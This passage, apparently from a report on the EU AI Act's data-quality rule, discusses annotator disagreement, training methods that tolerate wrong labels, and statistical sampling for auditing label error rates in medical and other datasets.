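A developer who wants to keep disagreement can record the share of annotators who chose each label. An early example is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built from 10,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, and trained models to match the resulting distributions. The models minimised the cross-entropy

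−Σ *p*(*c*) log *q*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of people who chose class *c* and *q*(*c*) is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose that 60% of people see a cat and 40% a dog. A model that is 99% sure of "cat" gets a penalty of 1.85, while one that answers 60% and 40% gets only 0.67. If the label were simply "cat", the overconfident model would do better, with a penalty of 0.01 against 0.51.

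Training on distributions raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%, and on quite different photographs from 49.4% to 51.4%. The models were also much less confident when they were wrong. These gains are modest for half a million judgements, which could instead have given one label each to half a million more photographs.

The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so people often disagreed because they could not see enough detail. Each animal was still either a cat or a dog. Label distributions can therefore be useful even if every item has a true label, because they show how well people can tell that label from the item.

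Language tasks give clearer cases of questions with more than one reasonable answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) describes ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. In one item, the text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. When asked whether it follows that the person is falling to safety, 50 people said it does and 50 said the text leaves it open.

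Other disputes disappeared when more people were asked. Three of the five original annotators had said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said this does not follow. Nie and colleagues had picked items from two older data sets because the first five annotators had split three to two. The majority label changed for 25% and 32% of these items, which is only about 4% and 5% of the full sets. A narrow vote among a few people is weak evidence that the winning label is right, and also weak evidence that the item is really ambiguous.

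The number of annotators needed depends on how the labels will be used. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers settled at 15 to 20 people per sentence. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), three annotators per item gave 81% of the full benefit for how well a model matched people's answers overall, but only 51% for how well it predicted which items divide people most. On the second measure, even 20 annotators gave only 89%, and few providers could pay 20 pathologists to read every slide.

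Since 2021, researchers have also run public competitions on data that keep the disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third.

### Testing a model when the truth is uncertain

Medical test sets usually have a handful of expert opinions per case. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied a test set of skin photographs with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the diagnoses they thought likely for each photograph. The paper distinguishes uncertainty that more or better annotators could reduce from uncertainty that remains because a photograph contains too little information.

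The researchers used a statistical model to draw many distributions of the diagnosis that were consistent with the rankings, rather than turning the rankings into one answer. They checked how often an AI model's three suggestions included the leading diagnosis. In one case, six dermatologists were mainly divided between haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One AI model suggested both and was right in every draw. Another suggested haemangioma but not melanoma and was right in 70% of the draws. A conventional test that had settled on haemangioma as the answer would have scored the two models equally.

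In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain, and a model's measured accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between draws. Grouping the 419 conditions into three risk levels made the labels more certain on average, but many cases stayed doubtful. This matters for a provider whose software only decides how urgently someone should see a doctor, because that decision may need less certainty than a full diagnosis.

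The method requires the user to choose how far to trust the dermatologists, and that choice changes the results. It also assumes that their opinions are independent given the distribution, and it cannot fully separate the two sources of uncertainty.

Ignoring disagreement among experts makes expertise hard to measure. If experts split evenly between two answers to a question and the test set accepts only one, an expert will match it about half the time, the same as someone tossing a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the truth is very uncertain, a test may not distinguish an expert from a random labeller.

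### Error as a departure from the guideline

Some developers need one consistent answer even on subjective questions. A social media company, for example, has to apply its own definition of hate speech even if its annotators disagree with it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They contrast it with descriptive annotation, which records what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means either that an annotator misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate.

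Sixty annotators, randomly divided into three groups, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group with only a short definition, and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines, so the detail produced the agreement.

Aroyo and Welty object that detailed guidelines can remove disagreement without improving the labels. They describe a guideline that told annotators to treat geographical relations as fixed. One sentence was about someone who had left the capital to escape the chaos there. Annotators who followed the guideline had to label it as placing that person in the capital, which misdescribed the sentence.

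Guidelines also have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. But a critic can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder when the rule exists only in the annotators' heads.

### What "free of errors" could mean for an even split

Article 10(3) does not define an error, so the legal status of the five tied growths depends on which account one adopts.

If each growth has a true label, then judging by the votes alone, "cancer" is as likely to be wrong as right. The provider would have to look for better evidence, such as a further test or the patient's later history. If none exists, the words "to the best extent possible" would probably excuse a wrong guess. Asking more pathologists may help less than it seems to, because they could all make the same mistake.

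If both readings are reasonable, neither opinion is an error, but storing one of them as settled fact would be. The record "three for cancer, three for wart" would be correct, much as the examiner's comments in *Nowak* were accurate if they recorded what the examiner thought.

If labels must follow a guideline, whether a label is wrong depends on the guideline's rule. For software that decides which patients see a specialist, the provider might tell its staff to enter "cancer" whenever at least two of six pathologists suspect it. "Wart" would then be an error in all five cases, and an inspector could find it by counting votes. The rule would also help the provider meet its duty under Article 10(2) to formulate what its data are supposed to measure. But the rule itself has to suit the software's intended purpose. A provider that entered every tie as "wart" could apply its guideline perfectly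 and still train software to miss cancers.

The most workable reading is that a label is an error if it misstates what it is supposed to record. The provider must specify what that is, and the specification must fit the product. The label "at least two of six pathologists suspected cancer" can then be free of errors even though nobody knows whether cancer is present.

For test data, the choice of label can change a model's score. The five ties are 6.8% of the 73 growths, so a model that calls all five cancer will score almost seven percentage points higher if their test label is "cancer" than if it is "wart". A provider could publish both scores, or average over the possible labels as Stutz and colleagues do. Deleting the ties would make the test less realistic, as with ImageNet's ambiguous images.

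### Can careless labelling pass as variation?

If disagreement is not necessarily error, a provider could hire cheap, inattentive annotators and describe their inconsistent labels as a range of views. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that some of the apparent variation in their data was error. Their four annotators wrote a reason for each label and, at least a month later, judged all the reasons without being told who had written them. For 129 of the 878 distinct labels, no annotator who had given the label still stood by any of their reasons for it. The items came from ChaosNLI's contested examples, so ordinary data should contain fewer such cases.

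The same experiment also supplies much of the reply. After the annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so care reduced the disagreement without ending it. Someone who wants to keep disagreement therefore needs separate evidence that the annotators were careful, and researchers have several ways to get it:

- **Hidden check items.** Nie and colleagues mixed in questions on which almost everyone agrees, at a rate of one in ten. They blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of these wrong or four in a row. Including an earlier training phase, they blocked 14% of workers, on top of the 40% who failed the entry test. Peterson and colleagues used a similar check and excluded 14 of 2,571 people.
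- **Comparison with other annotators.** Aroyo and Welty flag people who consistently disagree with the crowd and with every other individual, after setting aside the unclear sentences. They report that their measures are over 90% effective at identifying poor workers. The approach could also flag a lone expert among novices.
- **Reasons and second looks.** Asking for a reason, and later asking the same person to judge it, exposes labels that even their authors would not defend. In *EVADE* (2025), language models write and check the reasons, which would be cheaper. GPT-4 was the best automatic detector that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried, but it still did worse than people.

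None of these checks catches every error. An annotator can be attentive on easy check items and lazy on hard ones, and an annotator with a mistaken belief will repeat the error on a second look. Still, a provider that can't show it used any of these checks has little basis for calling its annotators' disagreements legitimate.

Reducing annotators' answers to one label per item does not prevent carelessness either. A two-to-one vote between careless annotators and a unanimous vote among careful ones produce the same entry in the data set. Plank urges developers to release each annotator's labels and describe how they collected them. With those records, a regulator could see who disagreed, how often and on which items, and ask the provider why.

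## Can training methods that tolerate wrong labels satisfy the standard?

Even careful annotators get some labels wrong. Instead of searching for the remaining errors, a provider can use noise-robust training, a family of methods meant to produce a good model even when some training labels are wrong. These methods work very well for some kinds of error and cannot work for others. They also raise a legal problem, because Article 10(3) sets requirements for data sets, and many of these methods change only how the model learns, not the data.

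### Why random errors can be harmless

Suppose that software has to decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and let η (eta) be the true probability of pneumonia for films that look a certain way. The best classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever η is above one half. Now let every label flip with the same probability ρ (rho). A label then reads "pneumonia" if the film shows it and the label did not flip, or if the film is clear and the label did. The probability of a "pneumonia" label is therefore η̃ = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η), which *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) writes as (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ. Subtracting one half gives

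η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

If ρ is below one half, both sides have the same sign, so a model that learned the noisy labels perfectly would give every film the same answer as one that learned the correct labels.

Training can tolerate more wrong labels when there are more classes, because the wrong labels are spread over more alternatives. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts the limit for *K* equally confusable classes at a noise rate of (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the general condition that the noise must not change any item's most likely class.

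Even harmless noise increases the number of examples a model needs, because the factor (1 − 2ρ) shrinks the gap between the two answers. In the error bounds in *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024), the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². A noise rate of 10% therefore requires about 1.6 times as many labels as with clean labels, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

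The model's probabilities also change, even where its yes-or-no answers do not. If ρ is 0.2, a model that fits the noisy labels will never output a risk below 20% or above 80%. Software meant to flag patients with a risk above 10% would flag everyone, unless the developer knew ρ and converted the probabilities back.

### When the errors favour one answer

Labels extracted from reports rarely flip equally in both directions. Suppose that 30% of pneumonia films carry the label "clear" and 10% of clear films carry the label "pneumonia". Then

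η̃ = 0.7η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.6η + 0.1

A film with an even chance of pneumonia now has a "pneumonia" label with probability 0.4, so the right threshold for the noisy probabilities falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A developer who keeps 0.5 in effect requires a true probability of two thirds, and the software will clear patients whose true probability of pneumonia is, for example, 0.6.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) gives the threshold for any pair of rates as (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, where ρ₊ is the share of positives flipped and ρ₋ the share of negatives flipped. The developer can move the threshold, or get the same effect during training by counting a mistake on a "pneumonia" label 1.5 times as much as one on a "clear" label (weights of 0.6 and 0.4).

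### Correcting the loss with a table of flip rates

During training, a loss function gives the model a penalty for each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total. If the developer knows the flip rates, the penalties can be altered so that the wrong labels cancel out on average. Let *L*₊ be the penalty the model's answer would get if the label were "pneumonia", and *L*₋ the penalty if it were "clear". For a film labelled "pneumonia", Natarajan and colleagues replace *L*₊ with

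[(1 − ρ₋)*L*₊ − ρ₊*L*₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With the rates above, this is 1.5*L*₊ − 0.5*L*₋, and the matching penalty for a film labelled "clear" is about 1.17*L*₋ − 0.17*L*₊. A film that really shows pneumonia gets the first penalty 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The average is exactly *L*₊, the penalty the correct label would have given.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this idea to many classes. Their table *T* gives, for every pair of classes, the probability that an item of one class carries the label of the other. A variant called forward correction did best in their experiments:

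1. Train an ordinary model on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, find the item that this model assigns to the class most confidently, and assume that it certainly belongs there. The label probabilities that the model predicts for this "perfect example" form one row of the table.
3. Train a new model, passing its probabilities through the table before computing the penalty. If it gives a film an 80% chance of pneumonia, the table turns this into a 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 58% chance that the label says so. Training compares the recorded label with the 58%.
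4. In use, leave out the table and report the 80%.

The weak point is the second step, estimating the table, which Patrini and colleagues call the bottleneck. If the clearest pneumonia film in the collection is only 90% certain to show pneumonia, its label will be "pneumonia" 64% of the time, and the developer will conclude that 36% of positives are mislabeled when the true figure is 30%. Perfect examples may be hard to find for a diagnosis like atypia in breast biopsies, where pathologists often disagree with their own earlier opinion.

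*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that noisy labels alone do not determine the best classifier if the developer doesn't know the flip rates. This holds even when the rates depend only on the class and the developer knows how common each class is. The only exception is when there are two equally common classes.

### Losses that random labels cannot mislead

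Another approach needs no flip rates. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains the idea, which goes back to work by Ghosh and colleagues. A loss is symmetric if the penalties for any answer, summed over all possible labels, always equal the same constant *c*. One example is the penalty 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. With two classes, the two penalties always add up to 1.

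Suppose that a share *p* of the labels are random draws from *K* classes. The expected loss is then

(1 − *p*) × (loss on correct labels) + *pc*/*K*

The last term is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the correct ones. The usual loss, cross-entropy, lacks this property because its penalty has no upper limit. A model that gives a wrong label a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 under cross-entropy and only 0.99 under the symmetric loss, so cross-entropy pushes it much harder to fit the wrong label. The drawback of the symmetric loss is that a model may also learn too little from correct labels on difficult items. Some methods therefore mix the two kinds of loss.

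### Networks that memorise their mistakes

Even if random noise is harmless in theory, ordinary training copes with it only for a while. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, randomly made half the labels wrong in a set of tissue images with nine classes. An ordinary network reached 93.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, but its accuracy had fallen to 52.3% by the end of training.

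The network had memorised its labels. Large networks first learn patterns that many items share, which the correct labels mostly follow. They then have enough capacity left to learn the exceptions one by one, including the wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks for 40 passes through the data, by which time the networks reproduced 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. In one data set, 39% of the labels were wrong, but the trained model's predictions differed from the labels for only 0.6% of items. A provider that looked for errors by comparing a fully trained model's predictions with its training labels would conclude that the data were almost clean.

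Several methods use the order in which networks learn. Early in training, an item with a large loss is more likely to have a wrong label. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side. Each network picks the items in each small batch on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The share of items kept depends on the noise rate, which the developer has to know or guess. DivideMix instead works out from the data which labels to trust, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for labels that are probably right and one for the rest. It discards the suspect labels but keeps the items, and the networks supply new labels for them.

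A developer can also remove suspect items and retrain from scratch. Confident learning finds suspect items using models that were not trained on them. Li and colleagues use the finished model instead. For each training item, they compute which parts of the network would have to change to fit its label better, ignoring the size of the change. A cat image labelled "dog" produces a pattern of changes that matches neither the cats nor the dogs, but when they relabel it "cat", the pattern matches the cats. This check took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes for confident learning.

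Removing the flagged images and retraining raised accuracy in all 22 tests with noisy labels, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number at random changed little. Much of that average comes from four tests in which 60% of the labels were random, where accuracy rose by 28 to 47 points. The gains in the other 18 must have averaged less than 7 points. Confident learning gave almost the same accuracy after retraining (90.3% against 90.2%), though it removed more correctly labelled images. The new method found errors much less reliably in text than in images.

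### Tests on real human errors

Researchers used to test these methods mainly on labels they had corrupted themselves. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, instead paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. The majority label was wrong for 9% of the images and a single worker's label for about 18%. The researchers also built a "worst" set by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. They then measured accuracy on the standard test set:

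| Training method | Original labels | Majority label (9% wrong) | One worker (17% wrong) | Worst label (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 93.0% | 88.2% | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Co-teaching+ (a later version) | 92.4% | 90.6% | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% |

DivideMix with 40% of the labels wrong did about as well as ordinary training with the original labels. It also outperformed ordinary training when both used the original labels, so part of its advantage comes from refinements other than its handling of wrong labels. Still, the wrong labels lowered its score by less than three points.

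The human errors did more damage than artificial ones. When the researchers flipped labels at random using the same table of flip rates, ordinary training lost nine points less on the worst set. People tend to mislabel misleading images, and networks memorise such mistakes more easily. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and found that the flip rates differed between groups far more than chance could explain. Forward correction assumes the rates are the same, which may be why it helped so little. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) notes that this assumption is still standard in the field, and that methods based on it have worked in practice even where it may not hold.

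Zhu and colleagues later ranked first on these data without any noise-robust method. They trained only a linear classifier on top of an unchanged network that had already learned to describe images without using labels. Such a classifier has little capacity to memorise individual wrong labels.

### Medical labels

The results on medical images are much less encouraging. Ma and colleagues compared ten robust methods with ordinary training on seven data sets, three of which had real label errors. In DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs, community health workers labeled the training images and experts agreed on the correct grades. Kaggle DR+ also contains retinal photographs, and the CheXpert chest X-rays have labels extracted from reports. The table gives the accuracy of five methods when the developer stops training at the point that scores best on noisy validation labels.

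| Training method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.4% | 67.2% | 34.3% |
| Robust loss (SCE) | 55.1% | 65.5% | 38.2% |
| Table of flip rates (VolMinNet) | 47.7% | 57.4% | 39.4% |
| Co-teaching | 36.9% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| DivideMix | 52.7% | 67.4% | 33.6% |

On DRTiD, ordinary training beat all ten methods, but only when it was stopped in time. By the end of training, its score had dropped to 46.4%, below the robust loss at 56.0%. DRTiD has only 1,600 training images, and the researchers used the settings each method's inventors recommended, mostly for everyday photographs, so better tuning might have helped. But a provider can't assume that a method that excelled on everyday photographs will work on retinal images.

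Training methods that tolerate wrong labels do worst on rare conditions. In a set of skin images with seven classes, Ma and colleagues made 20% of the labels wrong, choosing mistakes that a model would find plausible. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the most common class. For two rare classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Co-teaching selects images with small losses, but a network that has seen few examples of a disease has a large loss on all of them, so the method treats them as labelling mistakes. On DRTiD, Co-teaching also failed completely on severe and proliferative disease, the last two of the five grades and the most important to catch in screening.

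The researchers then changed one of the other methods, DISC, to use a separate cut-off for each class, among other adjustments. Its accuracy on DRTiD rose from 44.3% to 58.2%, still slightly below the accuracy of ordinary training.

### What noisy labels cannot reveal

Even better algorithms cannot always determine from the data alone whether the labels are right. Suppose that 20% of the films from a hospital's portable scanner are labeled "pneumonia". The labels may all be right, or half of the patients may have had pneumonia and the labels missed 60% of them. Both possibilities produce exactly the same data, so no training method can tell them apart, and someone has to read some of the films again to find out which is true.

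In technical terms, flip rates that depend on the item are unidentifiable. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) get round this in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* by assuming that similar items have similar flip rates. That may be reasonable for blurred photographs, but it would not help with the scanner, whose films all look alike and could all have the same high error rate. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes medical diagnosis as the standard example of item-dependent noise.

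Some errors that depend on the item do no harm. If blurred films have more wrong labels than sharp ones, but equally in both directions and in fewer than half the cases, the equation at the start of this section still holds for each film. The damage comes from items on which the errors reverse the most likely label. Zhu and colleagues show that if these items make up a share ε of all items in a two-class task, no method can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible. Given enough data, training that ignores the noise is at most about ε above it. If a provider's extraction program reverses the likely answer for 4% of patients, a better algorithm could therefore improve the guarantee from four percentage points above the best possible error rate to two at best. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar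 result and conclude that learning from noisy labels in this setting is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions.

Methods that search for wrong labels have the same weakness. In photographs that crowd workers had sorted into 100 classes, Li and colleagues found 54% of the wrong labels that named a very different kind of thing, but only 28% of those that named a related one. In images that people disagreed about, they found between 11% and 18% of the errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, note that researchers have no clear consensus on the best way to find wrong labels.

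Robust training also doesn't correct the labels used to evaluate the model. If these share the training labels' mistakes, the developer may discard the better model. Wrong validation labels cause problems earlier, when the developer uses them to choose which version of a model to keep from training. On DRTiD, Co-teaching reached 48.2% at its best point in training, but the version chosen using noisy validation labels scored 36.9%. A provider that relies on robust training therefore still needs validation and test sets that people have checked.

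### Does robustness count as compliance?

A provider could cite the words "in view of the intended purpose" to argue that an error does not matter legally if it changes none of the software's decisions. Kretschmer and colleagues offer some support for this. They observe that random flaws, such as lens flare in photographs, are critical for a self-driving car, which has little margin for inaccuracy, but much less so for a system that only advises a person.

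*PETLP* (2025), a proposal for handling social media data in research, goes further and argues that Article 10(3) concerns the statistical properties of the data set as a whole, so a provider may add noise for privacy if the result is still fit for purpose and the provider justifies and documents the choice. The Article's wording only partly supports this. In the European Commission's online edition, "appropriate statistical properties" appears in a later sentence than the one that requires data to be free of errors. These look like two separate requirements, so a provider that meets the statistical one would still have to meet the one on errors.

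The privacy example nevertheless contains the best argument for robust training. In that example, a program deliberately flips 12% of 100,000 labels. If 5% of the films show pneumonia, about 16% are labeled "pneumonia" after the flipping. The data are badly misleading until the developer corrects for the known flip rate. Recital 67 protects such techniques, which implies that a provider may sometimes leave wrong labels in the data and handle them in training.

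That reasoning does not easily apply to accidental errors, because the provider of the pneumonia software does not know how often its extraction program fails, or on which patients, unless it has checked a sample by hand.

The wording of Article 10(3) also counts against the provider. Its requirement applies to the data sets, and training with a corrected or symmetric loss does not fix any of the wrong labels in them. If most of the errors come from one misread phrase, as in the earlier example, cleaner data were clearly possible. Robust training might not have limited the harm either, because the phrase "no longer any sign of pneumonia" appears in the reports of recovering patients, and the model could therefore learn that recovering lungs show pneumonia.

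Methods that remove or replace labels have a stronger claim to meet the standard because they change the data. A provider could argue that a label its method discarded is no longer part of the training data. This argument is strongest if the provider removes the suspect labels once and keeps the cleaned set, which an inspector can then examine. Co-teaching chooses which examples to use afresh in every batch, so it produces no such set.

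However, removing examples with suspect labels can breach other requirements, because the data must also be representative and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If a selection method drops every correct example of a rare disease, the remaining data meets neither requirement. A hiring tool's training data could lose unusual career histories in the same way. Under Recital 67, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes in its guidance for such tools, data should reflect the particular setting in which the system will operate. A provider that removes suspect examples should therefore count them by class and by group before it retrains.

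Robust training is most defensible for the errors that remain after the provider has corrected those it could reasonably find. To show that its method tolerates these errors, the provider would need a test set with sound labels and a hand-checked sample showing that the errors are not concentrated in one class or group. Otherwise, it would be making a claim about errors it has never examined. With the sample and test set, it can argue that a third reading of every film would cost a great deal and change no decision.

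## How many labels must be checked, and how many errors are too many?

A provider has to check some labels by hand to show that few errors remain in its data. How many labels it must check depends on what it wants to claim, and the claim it needs depends on what the software is for.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that the provider of the pneumonia software picks *n* labels at random, has radiologists check them and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the labels is wrong, the probability of such a clean sample is

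(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 299, the chance of a clean sample is just under 5%, and it is smaller if *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore say that 299 clean labels give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The same confidence in a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean labels. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean labels support a rate below 3/*n*.

A provider can still claim an error rate below 1% if the sample contains errors, but it must check more labels: 473 if one is wrong, or 628 if two are. It must choose the sample size beforehand, because adding labels until the result looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless. The size of the data set hardly matters, so a sample of 299 works about as well for ten million films as for 100,000.

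The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If the 299 films come from only 60 patients, and a program misread the same phrase in all of a patient's reports, the sample contains much less information than 299 independent films would. For the same reason, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend sampling whole sentences rather than separate phrases. With X-rays, the provider should sample patients rather than individual films.

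If an auditor finds several errors in a sample, the true error rate can only be estimated within a range. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), Klie and colleagues calculate that, for a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, checking 100 labels estimates that rate to within about four percentage points, and checking 200 to within 2.75. They also surveyed papers that introduced new data sets. Only 18% of those with human labels reported an error rate, and among these the median sample was 200 labels and the median error rate was 6%. An audit with those median values would find 12 errors in 200 labels, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

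### Acceptance sampling and its two risks

Often the provider only needs to decide whether to use a batch of labels, which doesn't require knowing the exact error rate. Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling for such decisions. An inspector checks *n* random items and accepts the batch if at most *c* are defective. The method starts from two error rates, one that is acceptable and a higher one that is not. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, defines a risk for each rate. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch that has the acceptable rate, and such a rejection costs the provider money. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a batch that has the unacceptable rate. With AI software, users, patients and job applicants bear that risk.

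Suppose a provider considers an error rate of 1% acceptable and 3% unacceptable. It wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with 1% errors (the producer's risk) and at most a 10% chance of accepting one with 3% errors (the consumer's risk). The smallest plan that meets both limits is to check 390 labels and accept the batch if no more than seven are wrong. The table compares this plan with checking 299 labels and allowing no errors, and with a small plan from NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*. Each figure is the probability that the batch passes.

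| True error rate | 52 labels, up to 3 errors | 299 labels, no errors | 390 labels, up to 7 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99.9% | 22% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 5% | 96% |
| 2% | 98% | 0.2% | 48% |
| 3% | 93% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 74% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The small plan mainly protects the producer, since it passes more than a fifth of the batches in which one label in ten is wrong. Requiring a clean sample rejects too many good batches. A batch with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails 78% of the time. With 390 labels, the risks of passing bad batches and rejecting good ones are both tolerable, but a batch with 2% errors has about an even chance of passing.

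Auditors can save work by checking labels one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this with limits of 1% and 3% and a stricter producer's risk. On a text data set with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, reaching a verdict took 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. On film reviews, where the error rate of 2% fell between the two limits, it still took 462.

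A rejected batch needs correcting. If the provider does this by checking every label, careless labelling means much more checking. For batches of 10,000 and the 52-label plan, NIST calculates an average of 70 checks per batch when 1% of items are defective and almost 7,800 when 10% are. If the full check catches every defect, an average of at most 3.7% of items remain defective, whatever the initial defect rate.

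*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on the method, describes the acceptable rate as an "agreed upon" maximum. This suits a factory that buys components, but patients have no such agreement with a software provider. The provider usually chooses both rates and both risks itself.

### When the auditor is wrong too

These calculations assume that the auditor is always right. Suppose instead that an auditor catches 80% of wrong labels, wrongly flags 3% of good ones, and flags 5% of all labels. If *r* is the true error rate, then

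0.05 = 0.80*r* + 0.03(1 − *r*)

and *r* is about 2.6%. With *f* as the share flagged, the general formula is

*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the auditor flags (here 0.80) and specificity the share of good labels that the auditor passes (0.97). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Among 10,000 labels, this auditor would flag 208 of the 260 wrong ones and 292 good ones. Most of the flags would be false alarms, and 52 errors would remain.

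The correction depends on accurate figures for the auditor's own mistakes. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of good labels instead of 3%, the estimated error rate drops to zero, and if it wrongly flags 2%, the estimate rises to 3.8%. To measure these mistakes, a more reliable judge, such as a panel of specialists, has to recheck some of the same labels. If the panel confirms 200 labels as correct and the auditor had flagged six of them, the measured false alarm rate is 3%. But the real rate could be anything from about 1% to 6%, so the data set's error rate could be between zero and about 5%.

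Edwards and colleagues describe a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests, or 5.3%, were positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The error was that large mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one data set from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

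*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calculates error margins that include the uncertainty about the auditor. It also shows how to divide the panel's effort. By its variance formula, the panel in the example should recheck about 16 correct labels for every wrong one, because correct labels are so numerous that false alarms distort the total most.

### Deriving a limit from the purpose

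Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. The labels are right for all 500, but 2% of the 9,500 healthy patients are wrongly labeled "ill". That makes 190 errors, or 1.9% of all labels, which a 2% limit would allow. But the test set has 690 positive labels, so by the formula given earlier for rare diseases, a perfect model's measured sensitivity is only 500/690, or 72.5%.

A provider can run this calculation backwards. Suppose the software clears films that no doctor will then read, so hospitals depend on the published sensitivity, and the provider decides that wrong labels may lower a perfect model's measured sensitivity by at most five percentage points. Then at least 95% of the positive labels must be right. That allows 26 false positives among the healthy patients, a rate of 0.28%, or about a seventh of the rate in the example. If the software only decides which films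 a radiologist reads first, the provider might tolerate a loss of ten points, which allows 55 false positives, or 0.58%. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a German catalogue for auditors, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) also point out that quality criteria depend heavily on the application, and contrast software that analyses job applications with software that inspects car bodies.

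The provider can check far fewer labels if it samples only from the positive ones. Finding no errors in 59 positive labels would support the claim that at least 95% of them are right. If the provider sampled from the whole test set, it would need about 1,150 labels without an error to support the equivalent claim.

If the errors are reversed, so that 190 of the ill patients are labeled "healthy", the overall error rate is still 1.9%. Measured against these labels, a perfect model gets a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98%, and the provider could not tell from these results that the labels miss 38% of the patients who are ill. One overall rate is therefore a poor threshold, and a provider needs a separate limit for each class.

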